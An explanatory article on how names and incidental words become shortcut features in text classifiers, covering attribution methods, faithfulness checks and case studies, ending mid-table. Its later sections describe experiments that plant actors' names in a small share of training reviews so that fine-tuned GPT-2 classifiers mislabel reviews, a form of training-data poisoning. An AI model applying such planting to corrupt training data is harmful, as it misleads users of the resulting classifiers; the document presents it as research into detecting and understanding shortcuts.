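# Names and rare words as dataset artifacts in explanations of text classifiers

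## What does it mean when an explanation highlights a name instead of an opinion?

A text classifier assigns each text one label from a fixed set. A sentiment classifier, for example, labels reviews positive or negative, while other classifiers separate toxic comments from harmless ones or sort questions by the kind of answer they call for. Developers usually build classifiers with machine learning. They supply labeled texts, and a training procedure adjusts the classifier until its output matches the labels as closely as it can. Because nobody specifies which words should count, researchers use explanation methods to find out afterwards, and many of these methods mark the words that were important to a prediction. The marked words are called highlights. Sun (2026) notes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that highlights are an intuitive way to show people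 how a model behaves, because they tie a prediction to visible parts of the text.

The highlights are often words that a person would have picked too, such as "boring" or "wonderful", but sometimes the top highlight is a name. Someone who sees "Spielberg" marked as the main reason for a positive label might take the name for a kind of praise, suspect that the explanation software is broken, or dismiss the explanation as nonsense. Which reaction is right depends on the training data, the classifier and the method that produced the highlight.

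### A classifier small enough to check by hand

One of the simplest text classifiers is logistic regression over a bag of words. "Bag of words" means that the classifier receives only the number of times each word occurs, without the order. Training gives every word in the vocabulary a weight. To classify a review, the program multiplies each word's count by its weight, adds up the results to get a sum s, and turns s into a probability that the review is positive:

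p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A sum of zero gives 0.5. Anything above zero makes the label positive.

Suppose training has produced the weights +1.6 for "spielberg", −1.4 for "boring" and +0.1 for "film". For the review "Spielberg, boring film", the sum is 1.6 − 1.4 + 0.1 = +0.3 and the probability is 0.57, so the classifier labels the review positive, though almost any human reader would call it negative. Without the name, the sum falls to −1.3 and the probability to 0.21, and the label changes to negative.

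The numbers are invented, but the pattern occurs in real classifiers. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) fitted this kind of classifier to movie reviews and found "spielberg" among its strongly positive words. Wang and Culotta count a word as genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect it to be a determining factor in choosing the label. "Spielberg" doesn't meet that condition, unlike "boring", because a director's name expresses no opinion of the film.

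Bag-of-words models are still useful for some tasks. In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, Qu, Guo and Wang (2025) trained a logistic regression to spot fake hotel reviews and measured an F1 score of 0.88 (F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1). Four language models from that year, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, scored between 0.30 and 0.59 when given an instruction but no examples. The comparison favours the logistic regression, which had seen labelled reviews, and newer language models may do better. The toy classifier here is useful mainly because all its workings are visible, so anyone can compare an explanation with what the classifier did. By contrast, a neural network has no single weight for "Spielberg", because the effect of a word depends on the words around it.

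### How a highlight gets its score

Feature attribution is the general name for methods that give each input word a score for its importance to a prediction. Software then highlights the words with the largest scores. (Instance attribution works on the other end of the process and looks for the training texts that most influenced a prediction.)

The scores for a linear model take almost no computation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that people who work with such models routinely debug a prediction by multiplying each coefficient by the feature's value. In the example every count is 1, so the scores equal the weights, and "Spielberg" ranks first.

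LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, works on any classifier because it needs only the classifier's outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it. The procedure deletes words from the text at random, runs the classifier on each damaged copy, and fits a small linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which words are present. Copies close to the original count for more in the fit. Formally, LIME looks for the linear model g that minimises

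Σ π(v) · (f(v) − g(v))² + Ω(g)

where the sum runs over the damaged copies v, f(v) is the classifier's probability for a copy, and π(v) is the weight that the copy receives for its closeness to the original. The term Ω(g) rules out any g that uses more than K words, so that the explanation stays short enough to read. The coefficients of g are the scores.

*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes LIME's default software in detail. The software makes 5,000 copies of the review. For each copy, it randomly picks how many distinct words to delete, then which ones, and removes every occurrence of them. The weight π depends only on the share of words deleted. For a three-word review, a copy missing one word gets a weight of 0.76, a copy missing two gets 0.24, and an empty copy gets almost zero. Applied to "Spielberg, boring film", this procedure gives about +0.34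 for "Spielberg", −0.29 for "boring" and +0.01 for "film". For texts close to this review, the presence of the name adds roughly 34 percentage points to the probability of a positive label. Mardaoui and Garreau also proved, reassuringly, that for linear models LIME's score for a word is close to the model's coefficient times the word's TF-IDF value, which is high for words frequent in the text and rare elsewhere.

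Gradient methods need access to the model's internals. They compute how fast the output changes when one part of the input changes slightly, which is the closest thing a neural network has to a coefficient. Since a network represents each word as a list of numbers, the gradient for a word is also a list, which must be reduced to one score. Multiplying each number in the gradient by the matching number for the word and adding the products keeps the sign, which is lost if the score is the gradient's vector length.

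Plain gradients have a known blind spot. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat from then on. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input accounts for the entire output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral baseline x′ (for text, usually all zeros), moves in a straight line to the real input x, and accumulates the gradients on the way:

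score of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Software approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient computations. The scores then add up to the difference between the output at x and the output at the baseline, which helps check the arithmetic. In the example, they add up to 0.07, the difference between 0.57 and the output of 0.50 for an empty review.

| Word | Weight × count | LIME | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
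|---|---|---|---|---|
| spielberg | +1.6 | +0.34 | +0.39 | +0.40 |
| boring | −1.4 | −0.29 | −0.34 | −0.35 |
| film | +0.1 | +0.01 | +0.02 | +0.02 |

SHAP, another widely used method, uses the Shapley value from game theory to score each word by the average change in the classifier's output when that word is added to different combinations of the other words.

Attention weights are the easiest source of highlights to obtain and the most disputed. Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, compute these weights as they combine information from different words, so they are already available for highlighting a text. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights often do not correlate with gradient scores, and that very different weights can produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that such findings do not disprove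 the usefulness of attention as explanation. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) summarises the exchange. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, later showed mathematically what attention weights leave out. The weights are never negative, so they cannot distinguish a word that pushed towards the label from one that pushed against it. They also omit the later steps of the computation, which can multiply the contribution of a high-attention word by zero. The derivation covers a single-layer network, but the objection is hard to dismiss for deeper networks, which have more of these later steps.

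### Dataset artifacts and shortcuts

A classifier can give "Spielberg" a weight of +1.6 because training rewards any feature that predicts the labels in the training texts, including features that predict them only in those texts. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) defines a dataset artifact using two distributions: D, from which the training texts came, and D*, the ideal distribution that represents the task people want done. A feature, such as the presence of the word "Spielberg", is a dataset artifact if it correlates with the label in D but not in D*. A word whose presence is a dataset artifact is called an artifact word.

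Sampling directly from D* is impossible, or at least expensive. Pezeshkpour and colleagues suggest imagining well-trained annotators with all the relevant expertise, who label texts carefully drawn from the population that the classifier will meet in use. What D* contains depends heavily on how one imagines this process. If Spielberg's films earn better reviews year after year, the link between his name and positive reviews may also hold in D*, and researchers disagree about whether to call it spurious in that case.

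Ordinary testing tends to miss artifacts because developers usually take the test texts from the same collection as the training texts. The accidental links appear in both, so a classifier that relies on them scores well. It can then make mistakes on newer texts where those links no longer hold. Wang and Culotta give the example of a new, bad Spielberg film, whose reviews the classifier may label positive because they contain his name.

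An artifact is a fact about data. Whether a trained model relies on it is a separate matter, and Pezeshkpour and colleagues are careful to say that a given model "may or may not exploit" it. A dataset artifact that a model does use in its predictions is a shortcut. Imagine two classifiers trained on the same reviews, one with the full vocabulary and one from which the developer has struck all personal names. The artifact is in the data of both. Only the classifier with the full vocabulary can turn the name into a shortcut. (Usage varies: Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, apply the word "shortcut" to the statistical pattern itself. Their illustration is a reviewer who sat down excitedly to a film starring Morgan Freeman and dozed off immediately.)

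The name's effect varies between predictions. In "Spielberg, boring film", the name decides the label. If "wonderful" is added to the vocabulary with a weight of +2.0, the classifier labels "Spielberg, wonderful film" positive with or without the name, so the shortcut changes only the classifier's confidence.

Counting how often "Spielberg" occurs in positive reviews can expose a suspicious link in the data, but it cannot show that any model relies on it. A highlight on the name is evidence about the model, though it gives no information about whether the link would hold in reviews from other sources.

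### Faithful and plausible

A highlight is evidence about the model only if it matches what the model did. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) explains that a plausible explanation can accompany a wrong prediction and can itself be unfaithful.

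The "Spielberg" highlight is faithful, and two common checks that Sun describes support this. Comprehensiveness measures how far the model's confidence drops when one deletes the highlighted words. Deleting "Spielberg" lowers the confidence from 0.57 to 0.21. Sufficiency measures whether the highlighted words alone preserve the prediction. A review consisting only of "Spielberg" gets 0.83, which is still positive. The highlight is also implausible, because the name gives no reason to think that anyone liked the film.

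An explanation can also be plausible but unfaithful. Suppose "wonderful" had a weight of only +0.2, and an explanation method marked it as the reason for the positive label on "Spielberg, wonderful film". Readers would find the explanation convincing, but it would be wrong, because the classifier got nearly all of its confidence from the director's name. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this possibly the worst case. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation that looks sound but isn't what drove the prediction.

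When a model relies on a shortcut, a faithful explanation will usually look wrong to someone who does not know about the shortcut, and that oddness can alert them to it. A developer who picks an explanation method because its highlights look sensible may unintentionally pick one that hides this kind of fault. Sun compared several forms of highlight explanation and found a tension between faithfulness and agreement with the words that human annotators had marked, particularly for explanations that link pairs of phrases.

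Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement has no place in measuring faithfulness, because people who could tell by looking would already understand the model and need no explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, since a silly-looking explanation would warn them of an error, even though the highlights would be unrelated to how the model worked.

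Some recent comparisons still treat plausible explanations as faithful ones. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) compared integrated gradients, attention and SHAP on a small sentiment model and rated integrated gradients the most reliable, partly because it highlighted words such as "wonderful" and "engaging". But the study judged faithfulness by whether the highlighted words "plausibly influence" the prediction. By that criterion, a method that correctly showed the model relying on "Spielberg" would have been rated less faithful.

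Deletion tests don't depend on human taste, but they can mislead. A sentence with words deleted may be unlike anything in the training data, so the model's output can change because the text is strange and not because the missing word mattered. This is a minor problem for a bag-of-words logistic regression, where removing a word just removes one term from a sum. For neural networks it is serious enough that Sun still calls faithfulness an open validation problem. Jacovi and Goldberg would replace the yes-or-no verdict with the question of how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input. That seems right, since a few highlighted words must leave out some of what a large network does.

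### Where an odd highlight can come from

Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, give two reasons why a predictive word can look odd. The training data may contain an anomaly that the model has learned, which is most likely when data is sparse, or the word may reflect a real pattern that is not obvious to the reader. A third possibility is that the explanation method has failed, in which case the model may not have relied on the word at all.

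Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a classifier that sorts questions by the type of answer they need. They found sensible triggers, such as "how many" for a number. They also found that the name "charles" was a trigger for yes-or-no questions, as in a question about whether the basketball player Charles Oakley had played more minutes than Robert Parish. This is probably a learned quirk, since the name has no bearing on whether a question needs a yes-or-no answer.

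Real patterns can look as strange as dataset artifacts. In reviews of car products, the word "fit" predicts a negative label. Qu, Arguello and Wang explain that buyers mention fit when a part did not fit, but see nothing worth reporting when it did. "Fit" is an unintuitive but valid word, meaning that its link to the label looks odd but recurs in new data. The same can be true of place names. "Chicago" predicts that a review of a Chicago hotel is fake, which Qu, Guo and Wang attribute to fake reviewers' habit of writing out a hotel's full name, including the city.

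Method errors take several forms. Lopardo and colleagues applied several methods to the same sentiment prediction. All of them gave "questionable" a high score, but only LIME and one of the gradient methods marked it as negative, and both attention-based methods ranked "popular" highest. Someone who saw only the attention scores would therefore interpret the same model differently. In Kancharla's small comparison, attention often highlighted punctuation and function words, and SHAP's scores varied between runs.

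LIME's explanations can also go wrong because of its settings. Mardaoui and Garreau varied the bandwidth, which controls how quickly a damaged copy's weight falls as more words are removed. The score for the word "came" in one review was negative at a low bandwidth and positive at a higher one, and they know of no principled way to choose the value. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) showed that poor parameter choices can make LIME miss important features entirely. Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledged from the start that there may be no faithful linear explanation if a model is highly non-linear even close to the text in question.

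It is therefore difficult to tell whether the model or the explanation method is at fault. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate the two. They used mathematical requirements instead, such as the rule that a feature must get a non-zero score if changing it alone changes the output. The researchers acknowledge that these requirements exclude only some bad methods and that the choice of baseline can still distort the result.

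Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, advise against treating agreement between explanation methods as proof. They scored internal features of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, on a sentiment task and compared the scores with what happened when they switched features off or turned them up. A method that estimated the size of an effect well did not necessarily get its direction right. Their features were not words, but the advice also applies to words, since the way to learn whether a word influences a prediction is to change it and see whether the prediction changes.

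Deleting the name from "Spielberg, boring film" lowers the probability from 0.57 to 0.21, so the highlight is not an error of the explanation method. The name's weight of +1.6 could come from a quirk of the training reviews or from a pattern that would recur elsewhere. Probing the classifier can't show which, because the weight would be the same in either case. Finding out requires reviews from outside the training collection.

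## Where have names and incidental words been caught standing in for a label?

In the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues tested a classifier on texts from outside its training collection. They trained a support vector machine, another type of classifier that can work without word order, to separate posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. The posts came from part of 20 Newsgroups, a collection from early internet discussion groups. The classifier's accuracy was 94.0% on held-out posts, which came from the same collection but were not used in training.

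LIME's highlights for one prediction included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers, the technical lines at the top of a post. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those texts were in the atheism class. When the headers were removed, the classifier used the names of people who posted often instead.

Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages for each class as an outside test. The classifier's accuracy on them was 57.3%, where chance is 50%. They also trained a second classifier after deleting many of the suspect words by hand, and it scored 88.6% on held-out posts and 69.0% on the web pages. Web pages differ from newsgroup posts in many other ways, so headers and names can't account for the whole fall from 94.0% to 57.3%. The second classifier's 11.7-point gain on the web pages is a better measure of how much those words hurt accuracy, though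 it is probably too low because the cleaning was incomplete.

### Leftover formatting and habitual authors

"Posting" is a formatting residue that software put into the texts, and it happened to be much more common in one class. The numeric ratings that some IMDB reviewers type into their reviews are a related case. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) report a more recent one in *UNMASK*. They searched several datasets automatically for surface features that go with a label, including RewardBench2, a collection of better and worse answers to the same prompts. In its section on factual accuracy, the presence of markdown headers helped predict which answer counted as better. They had no model to test at that point, so the result shows an artifact in the dataset but not yet that a model uses it as a shortcut.

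The posters' names have a different cause. Some people write almost entirely in one class. The same has happened on a larger scale in hate-speech data. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, recount that a single author wrote 70% of the sexist tweets in one dataset, and a single author wrote 90% of the racist ones. A classifier can do well on such data by learning one person's vocabulary. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, found that scores on popular abusive-language datasets drop a great deal in realistic settings with less of this sort of bias.

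A word can also stand in for a label when many writers share a habit. MNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs, and the classifier must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Paid workers wrote the second sentences, and they often used a negation such as "never" or "no" when they needed a contradiction. Ravuru and Srivastava found that the odds of a contradiction were 2.86 times as high when the second sentence contained such a word. They then had a language model rewrite sentences to remove the negation without changing the relation between the sentences in each pair. BERT, a widely used pretrained network from 2018, gave contradiction a probability about 8 percentage points lower on average after the rewrite.

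The strongest link found in MNLI was between the contradiction label and pairs with "always" or a similar word in the first sentence and "never" or a similar word in the second. Its odds ratio was 10, but the test did not show that BERT or its successor RoBERTa relied on this pattern. The pattern occurred in only 1% of contradictions, so using it may have helped the models little.

### People with a track record

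Wang and Culotta took the "spielberg" example from a logistic regression on 10,662 sentences from movie reviews, half of them positive. The classifier gave 366 words coefficients with an absolute value above 1. (A coefficient of 1 multiplies the odds of a positive label by about 2.7 each time the word occurs.) The positive words included "spielberg" and "animated" as well as "enjoyable" and "masterpiece". The negative words included "seagal", after Steven Seagal, an actor known mostly for martial-arts films. It counted more heavily toward a negative label than "failure" did.

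Two annotators sorted 264 of the strong words by hand and judged 90, about a third, to be incidental. The names included "Benigni", presumably the director and actor Roberto Benigni. In a sample of Kindle book reviews, more than half of the words they sorted were incidental.

The likely cause is Spielberg's track record, since critics may mostly have praised his films in the years the collection covers. Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, report that 92% of the texts containing "spielberg" in SST-2, a standard sentiment dataset, are positive. After training on SST-2, RoBERTa's internal representation of the name resembled those of "exquisite" and "remarkable". So a pretrained network can learn the link too, but this isn't independent evidence about Spielberg, because SST-2 draws on the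 same review sentences that Wang and Culotta used.

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested 13 features in BERT classifiers trained on SST-2 and IMDB reviews and found that the classifiers relied on none of them. Every feature was a group of opinion words, such as "superb" and "excellent", so this null result is not evidence against the findings on names.

Politicians' names can also stand in for a label. *Beyond the Surface* (Wessel and Horych, 2024) studied a RoBERTa classifier that marks news sentences as biased or unbiased according to their wording. Given only the words "Donald Trump", the classifier predicted "biased" with a confidence of 0.531. For "Hillary Clinton", it predicted "not biased" with a confidence of 0.809. This is weak evidence, because the first figure is close to chance and a bare name is an unusual input for a classifier trained on sentences.

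Their other tests are more informative. When they removed all named entities from the test sentences, the F1 score fell only from 0.82 to 0.79, which suggests that most of the classifier's performance did not depend on names. They also put different politicians' names into the same template sentences. The F1 score was 0.97 with conservatives, 0.91 with liberals and 0.89 with socialists, although the name should have made no difference.

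### Product lines and the vocabulary of a trade

In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2021) trained BERT on 80,000 Amazon reviews of kitchen products. Their list of shortcuts includes many brand names, such as Cuisinart, Pyrex, Breville, Zojirushi, Corelle and Oxo. They showed each candidate word in several sample sentences to three crowd workers, who judged whether it determined the sentiment. By this standard, all of the top 50 candidates from the kitchen reviews were incidental, compared with 56% for Yelp restaurant reviews and 32% for SST-2.

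A brand name, like a director's, can become associated with a label if most buyers in the collection liked or disliked the brand's products. The kitchen reviews seem to be an extreme case, perhaps because shoppers name the product so often. Even before Wang and colleagues filtered their candidates, the workers judged 39 of the 50 words with the highest attention scores from these reviews to be incidental, compared with 9 for Yelp and 1 for SST-2. Attention is a doubtful guide to what a model uses, so the 39 words may not all be shortcuts.

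A substitution test gives better evidence. It replaces a word with a comparable one and measures how the prediction changes. BERT labelled a review that mentioned a remote-control app "on my iPhone" as positive, but the label changed to negative when Wang and colleagues replaced "iPhone" with "ipod". In a complaint about a container that let bread go moldy, replacing "bread" with "loaf" in one place changed the label from negative to positive.

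The table gives examples of incidental words from three studies. Human annotators checked all of them.

| Texts | Classifier | Incidental words | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie-review sentences | Logistic regression | spielberg, animated, russian, culture, cinema | Wang and Culotta |
| SST-2 | BERT | recycled, seal, sitcom, longest, fallen | Wang and colleagues |
| SST-2 | RoBERTa | allow, void, default, sleeps, problem | Chew and colleagues |
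| Yelp reviews | BERT | ambiance, bartenders, patio, burgers, donuts | Wang and colleagues |
| Amazon kitchen reviews | BERT | Cuisinart, Pyrex, Breville, Zojirushi, Oxo | Wang and colleagues |
| Amazon reviews, mixed | RoBERTa | liberal, flashy, reverted, passive, washed | Chew and colleagues |
| Online comments | RoBERTa | Canada, witches, monkeys, defeating, animals | Chew and colleagues |

The two SST-2 lists share no top words, although the data is the same and the networks are closely related. The words found evidently depend a good deal on the search method. Some judgments are also debatable, because "problem" and "flashy" could easily express an opinion in a review. Annotators can judge whether a word looks like a reason for the label, but they can't tell from a few sentences whether the link would hold in new data. "Patio" or "ambiance" may therefore be unintuitive but valid, as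 "Chicago" is in fake hotel reviews.

### Groups that attract abuse

In toxicity data, group names are the words most likely to stand in for the label. People direct a lot of abuse at certain groups, so those names occur often in toxic comments, and a classifier may then treat the name itself as a sign of toxicity. The same can happen with an individual's name. The incidental words that Wang and Culotta found in toxic tweets included "edkrassen", a Twitter handle, probably because people sent abuse to its owner.

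Ravuru and Srivastava measured the effect on CivilComments, a large collection of comments from news sites. They had GPT-4o rewrite comments to remove a given kind of word while keeping the label correct. Removing racial or ethnic identifiers lowered BERT's probability for "toxic" by about 48 percentage points, removing religious terms lowered it by 43, and removing terms about sexual orientation lowered it by 49. RoBERTa gave similar results. Removing insults such as "idiot", which most people would consider genuine signs of toxicity, lowered the probability by 67 points. These figures are upper limits, because a rewrite often removed several suspicious features together.

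Commercial moderation services have the same fault. In 2024, Hartmann and colleagues sent about five million queries to five of them. They swapped identity terms in otherwise identical sentences, computed SHAP scores for individual words, and concluded that the services often rely on terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. In one test, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people. Only half of the 400 were toxic, so it flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless texts. Many of the texts in that dataset are machine-written, which calls for some caution, but the same service also flagged 58% of the harmless texts in a sample of human-written comments. Amazon's and OpenAI's services did better overall.

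Researchers sometimes deliberately create a link between incidental words and a label to study it. In one dataset of short biographies, the label is whether the person is a surgeon or another kind of physician, and its makers removed 90% of the female surgeons and male physicians. When Wang and colleagues trained BERT on this dataset, "ms.", "mrs.", "she", "her", "he" and "his" were among the ten words their method ranked highest.

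### Large language models and associations from pretraining

When a large language model classifies texts without being given labelled examples, there is no training set for the task that could contain artifacts, but similar-looking errors still occur. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrongly classified as toxic 674 of 1,381 CivilComments texts that contained an offensive term (49%) and 1,589 of 28,619 texts without one (6%).

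An offensive term is often a real sign of toxicity, so false alarms of the first kind look more like misreadings than shortcuts. The second kind is harder to explain and makes up 70% of the total because the group is so large. Identity terms may cause some of these errors, but the counts don't link the errors to any particular word. The counts are much weaker evidence than a substitution test, and newer models may behave differently.

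*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) adds "Morgan Freeman" to positive movie reviews and "Adam Sandler" to negative ones, then trains a simple classifier on top of DistilBERT, a compact pretrained network. The paper raises the possibility that the actors' names, unlike neutral made-up tokens, already have associations from pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict words in a huge body of text. If so, removing every one-sided mention of Freeman from the labelled reviews would not make his name neutral.

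However, the labelled data alone can teach a classifier to rely on names. When Eshuijs and colleagues planted actors' names in 1% of the training reviews, the classifier mislabelled every test review in which the name pointed to the wrong label.

### Coincidence

Some artifact words are associated with a label for no particular reason. This is probably true of "Charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question, and of "mike", which appears on Wang and Culotta's list for movie reviews. It is also hard to see why 94% of the comments containing "Canada" are toxic in the data that Chew and colleagues used.

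A rare word can occur in only one class by chance. Suppose half of all texts are positive, and a word unrelated to the label occurs in five texts. The chance that all five have the same label is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 16. A vocabulary with 1,600 such words would contain about 100 that occur in only one class. Chance can't explain "Posting", though, which occurred in more than a fifth of the training texts and almost always in the same class.

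Rare words can also top a ranking because of how researchers compile it. Wessel and Horych averaged LIME scores for 4,237 words in biased news sentences and found that the highest-scoring words, such as "Bizarrely", "Lefty" and "heartlessness", each occurred only once. They took this as a sign that the classifier gives too much weight to rare, loaded words, but called the result only suggestive. An average over one sentence varies more than an average over fifty, so words that occur once will tend to fill both ends of such a ranking whatever the classifier does. They also ran LIME with only 100 samples per sentence, far below its default of 5,000. And "heartlessness" arguably does indicate slanted reporting.

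### Why test accuracy hides all of this

Relying on an artifact causes almost no errors in a test, because test texts usually come from the same collection as the training texts. Suppose a word occurs in a share q of the texts, and a share r of those texts have the label that the word suggests. Always following the word will make a classifier mislabel a share q × (1 − r) of the test texts. For "Posting", q is 0.22 and r is 0.99, which gives an error rate of 0.0022, or about a fifth of a percentage point. If the word became useless as a clue, with r at 0.5, this error rate would rise to 11%, but no test on the original collection would show that.

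Chew and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a planted artifact. They selected Amazon reviews so that every training review containing "book" was positive and every one containing "movie" was negative. RoBERTa scored 95.7% on test reviews selected in the same way, but 53.3% on unselected reviews containing those words. A second RoBERTa, trained on unselected reviews, scored 94.8% on the first test and 95.6% on the second. A developer with only the first test would have chosen the worse classifier, which led by 0.9 points. In the newsgroup case, the worse classifier led by 5.4 points.

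Average accuracy also hides errors concentrated in a small part of the data. In Ravuru and Srivastava's study, the BERT classifier had an average accuracy of 92.6% on CivilComments, but only 59.0% on the worst of 16 groups of test comments, divided by label and by the identity group mentioned.

A classifier that relies on artifact words can still score well on the texts that contain them. In the kitchen reviews, BERT was right on 99.15% of the test reviews that contained one of the verified shortcuts, because the words still matched their usual labels in nearly all of them. For this reason, Wang and Culotta computed accuracy separately for the sentences that an artifact would mislead, such as negative ones with "spielberg" and positive ones with "seagal". This requires a list of suspect words, and a developer who has seen only a high test score has no reason to make one.

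## How does a name come to carry a label, and how few examples does it take?

A rare word can help a classifier fit the training labels by chance. If 10,000 words with no link to sentiment each occur in five reviews of a balanced collection, about 625 of them (1 in 16) will occur only in positive reviews or only in negative ones.

A simple way to turn such counts into a weight is to take log-odds with add-one smoothing:

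log-odds = ln((positive reviews + 1) / (negative reviews + 1))

Adding one to each count keeps the result finite when a word never occurs in one of the classes. A word that happens to occur in five positive reviews and no negative ones scores ln 6, or 1.79. A director's name with 18 positive and 2 negative reviews scores 1.85, and a genuine sentiment word such as "wonderful", with 180 and 20, scores 2.15. The word with only five reviews scores almost as high as the name, and not far below "wonderful", which occurs in 40 times as many reviews.

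Luck is a much worse explanation for the name's 18-to-2 split. If each of its 20 reviews were equally likely to be positive or negative, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4 times in 10,000. Significance tests on word counts use this kind of calculation to discard words whose link to a label could easily be due to chance. A name can pass such a test and still be an artifact word, because its link to the label may hold only in that collection.

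### What regularisation changes

Logistic regression doesn't compute each weight from a separate count. It adjusts all the weights together to fit the labels as well as possible. A word that occurs only in positive reviews then has no best weight, since every increase improves the fit slightly, and training would keep raising it forever. Developers usually prevent this with regularisation, which adds a penalty for large weights. In the common L2 version, training minimises

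Σ ln(1 + e^(−y·s)) + (λ/2) Σ w²

The first sum is over the reviews, where y is +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, and s is the sum of the review's word weights. The second sum is over the weights w, and the developer sets the strength of the penalty, λ.

The table shows the weights this formula produces for the three words above, assuming for simplicity that nothing else in the reviews affects the prediction.

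| Positive / negative reviews | No penalty | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 0 (lucky word) | no limit | 1.18 | 0.22 |
| 18 / 2 (name) | 2.20 | 1.54 | 0.54 |
| 180 / 20 (genuine word) | 2.20 | 2.09 | 1.54 |

The penalty for a given weight is the same for every word, but a rare word appears in fewer reviews, so its weight does less to reduce the model's prediction error. A strong penalty therefore nearly removes the lucky word and leaves "wonderful" with most of its weight. However, the formula does not include the reason a word goes with a label. A rare genuine word, such as "execrable", would shrink as much as a lucky one, and a name with 180 positive and 20 negative reviews would keep as much weight as "wonderful".

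In real reviews, other words can also predict the same label as a name. If most favourable reviews of Spielberg's films contain "masterpiece" or "superb", those words can account for the label, and his name adds little. The name helps the classifier most with reviews whose other words leave the label unclear, such as those that mainly summarise the plot or use irony.

Neural networks have enough parameters to learn patterns from individual training examples. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) measured how few examples an image classifier needs to associate a pattern with a class. They added a fixed pattern, such as a small square or random noise, to a few training images of one class. They then added it to test images and counted how often the network's probability for that class rose by more than 10 percentage points. With the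 strongest noise pattern, altering one to three images among 50,000 or more was enough to produce a clear effect. L2 regularisation and adding random noise to the training images each reduced the effect.

A network probably learns less easily from a rare name than this result suggests, because strong noise changes pixels all over the image, while a name is only a word or two in a review. Yang and colleagues found that small, compact patterns generally had less effect than scattered ones.

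### Planting actors' names in reviews

Eshuijs and colleagues ran the closest equivalent experiment on text. They built a dataset called ActorCorr from IMDB reviews by automatically detecting people's names and replacing each with a slot for any actor's name. They matched actors by gender so that the pronouns still made sense. They also shortened each review to two sentences, around a name where possible. The resulting training set had 24,862 reviews, half of them positive.

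For each classifier, they planted one "good" actor's name only in positive training reviews and one "bad" actor's name only in negative ones. The four pairs were Morgan Freeman and Adam Sandler, Meryl Streep and Kristen Stewart, Tom Hanks and Nicolas Cage, and Cate Blanchett and Megan Fox. They chose the actors arbitrarily, not as a judgment of anyone's acting. Each classifier was a GPT-2 model that they fine-tuned (trained further) on the labelled reviews to answer "A" for negative or "B" for positive.

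For the test, they took about 10,000 other reviews and made three versions of each, with the original actor, the good actor and the bad actor. The table shows the average accuracy of four classifiers when 0.3% of the training reviews, or 72 reviews, contained a planted name. (The paper once prints this as 0.03%, which would be only about seven reviews.)

| Test reviews | Good actor | Original actor | Bad actor |
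|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

A misleading name lowered accuracy by 29.8 points on positive reviews and 36.5 points on negative ones, an average of 33 points. When negative reviews named the good actor, the classifier labelled two thirds of them positive, which is worse than random guessing. Accuracy rose when the name pointed to the correct label.

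The short excerpts may have made the effect larger. Two sentences often contain little opinion, and accuracy with the original names averaged only 77%. A full review would give the classifier more evidence besides the name.

### How many reviews are enough

Eshuijs and colleagues also varied how often the planted names occurred. The next table shows how accuracy on negative reviews changed, in percentage points, when the good actor's name replaced the original name. The counts marked "about" were calculated from the percentages.

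| Reviews with the planted name | Freeman | Streep | Hanks | Blanchett |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (about 2) | +1.3 | +2.1 | −0.7 | −5.5 |
| 0.03% (about 7) | +0.7 | −0.8 | +0.5 | −7.2 |
| 0.1% (24) | −15.9 | −0.8 | −0.1 | −14.9 |
| 0.3% (72) | −24.1 | −51.3 | −41.0 | −29.6 |
| 1% (about 240) | −81.8 | −67.8 | −70.3 | −73.1 |

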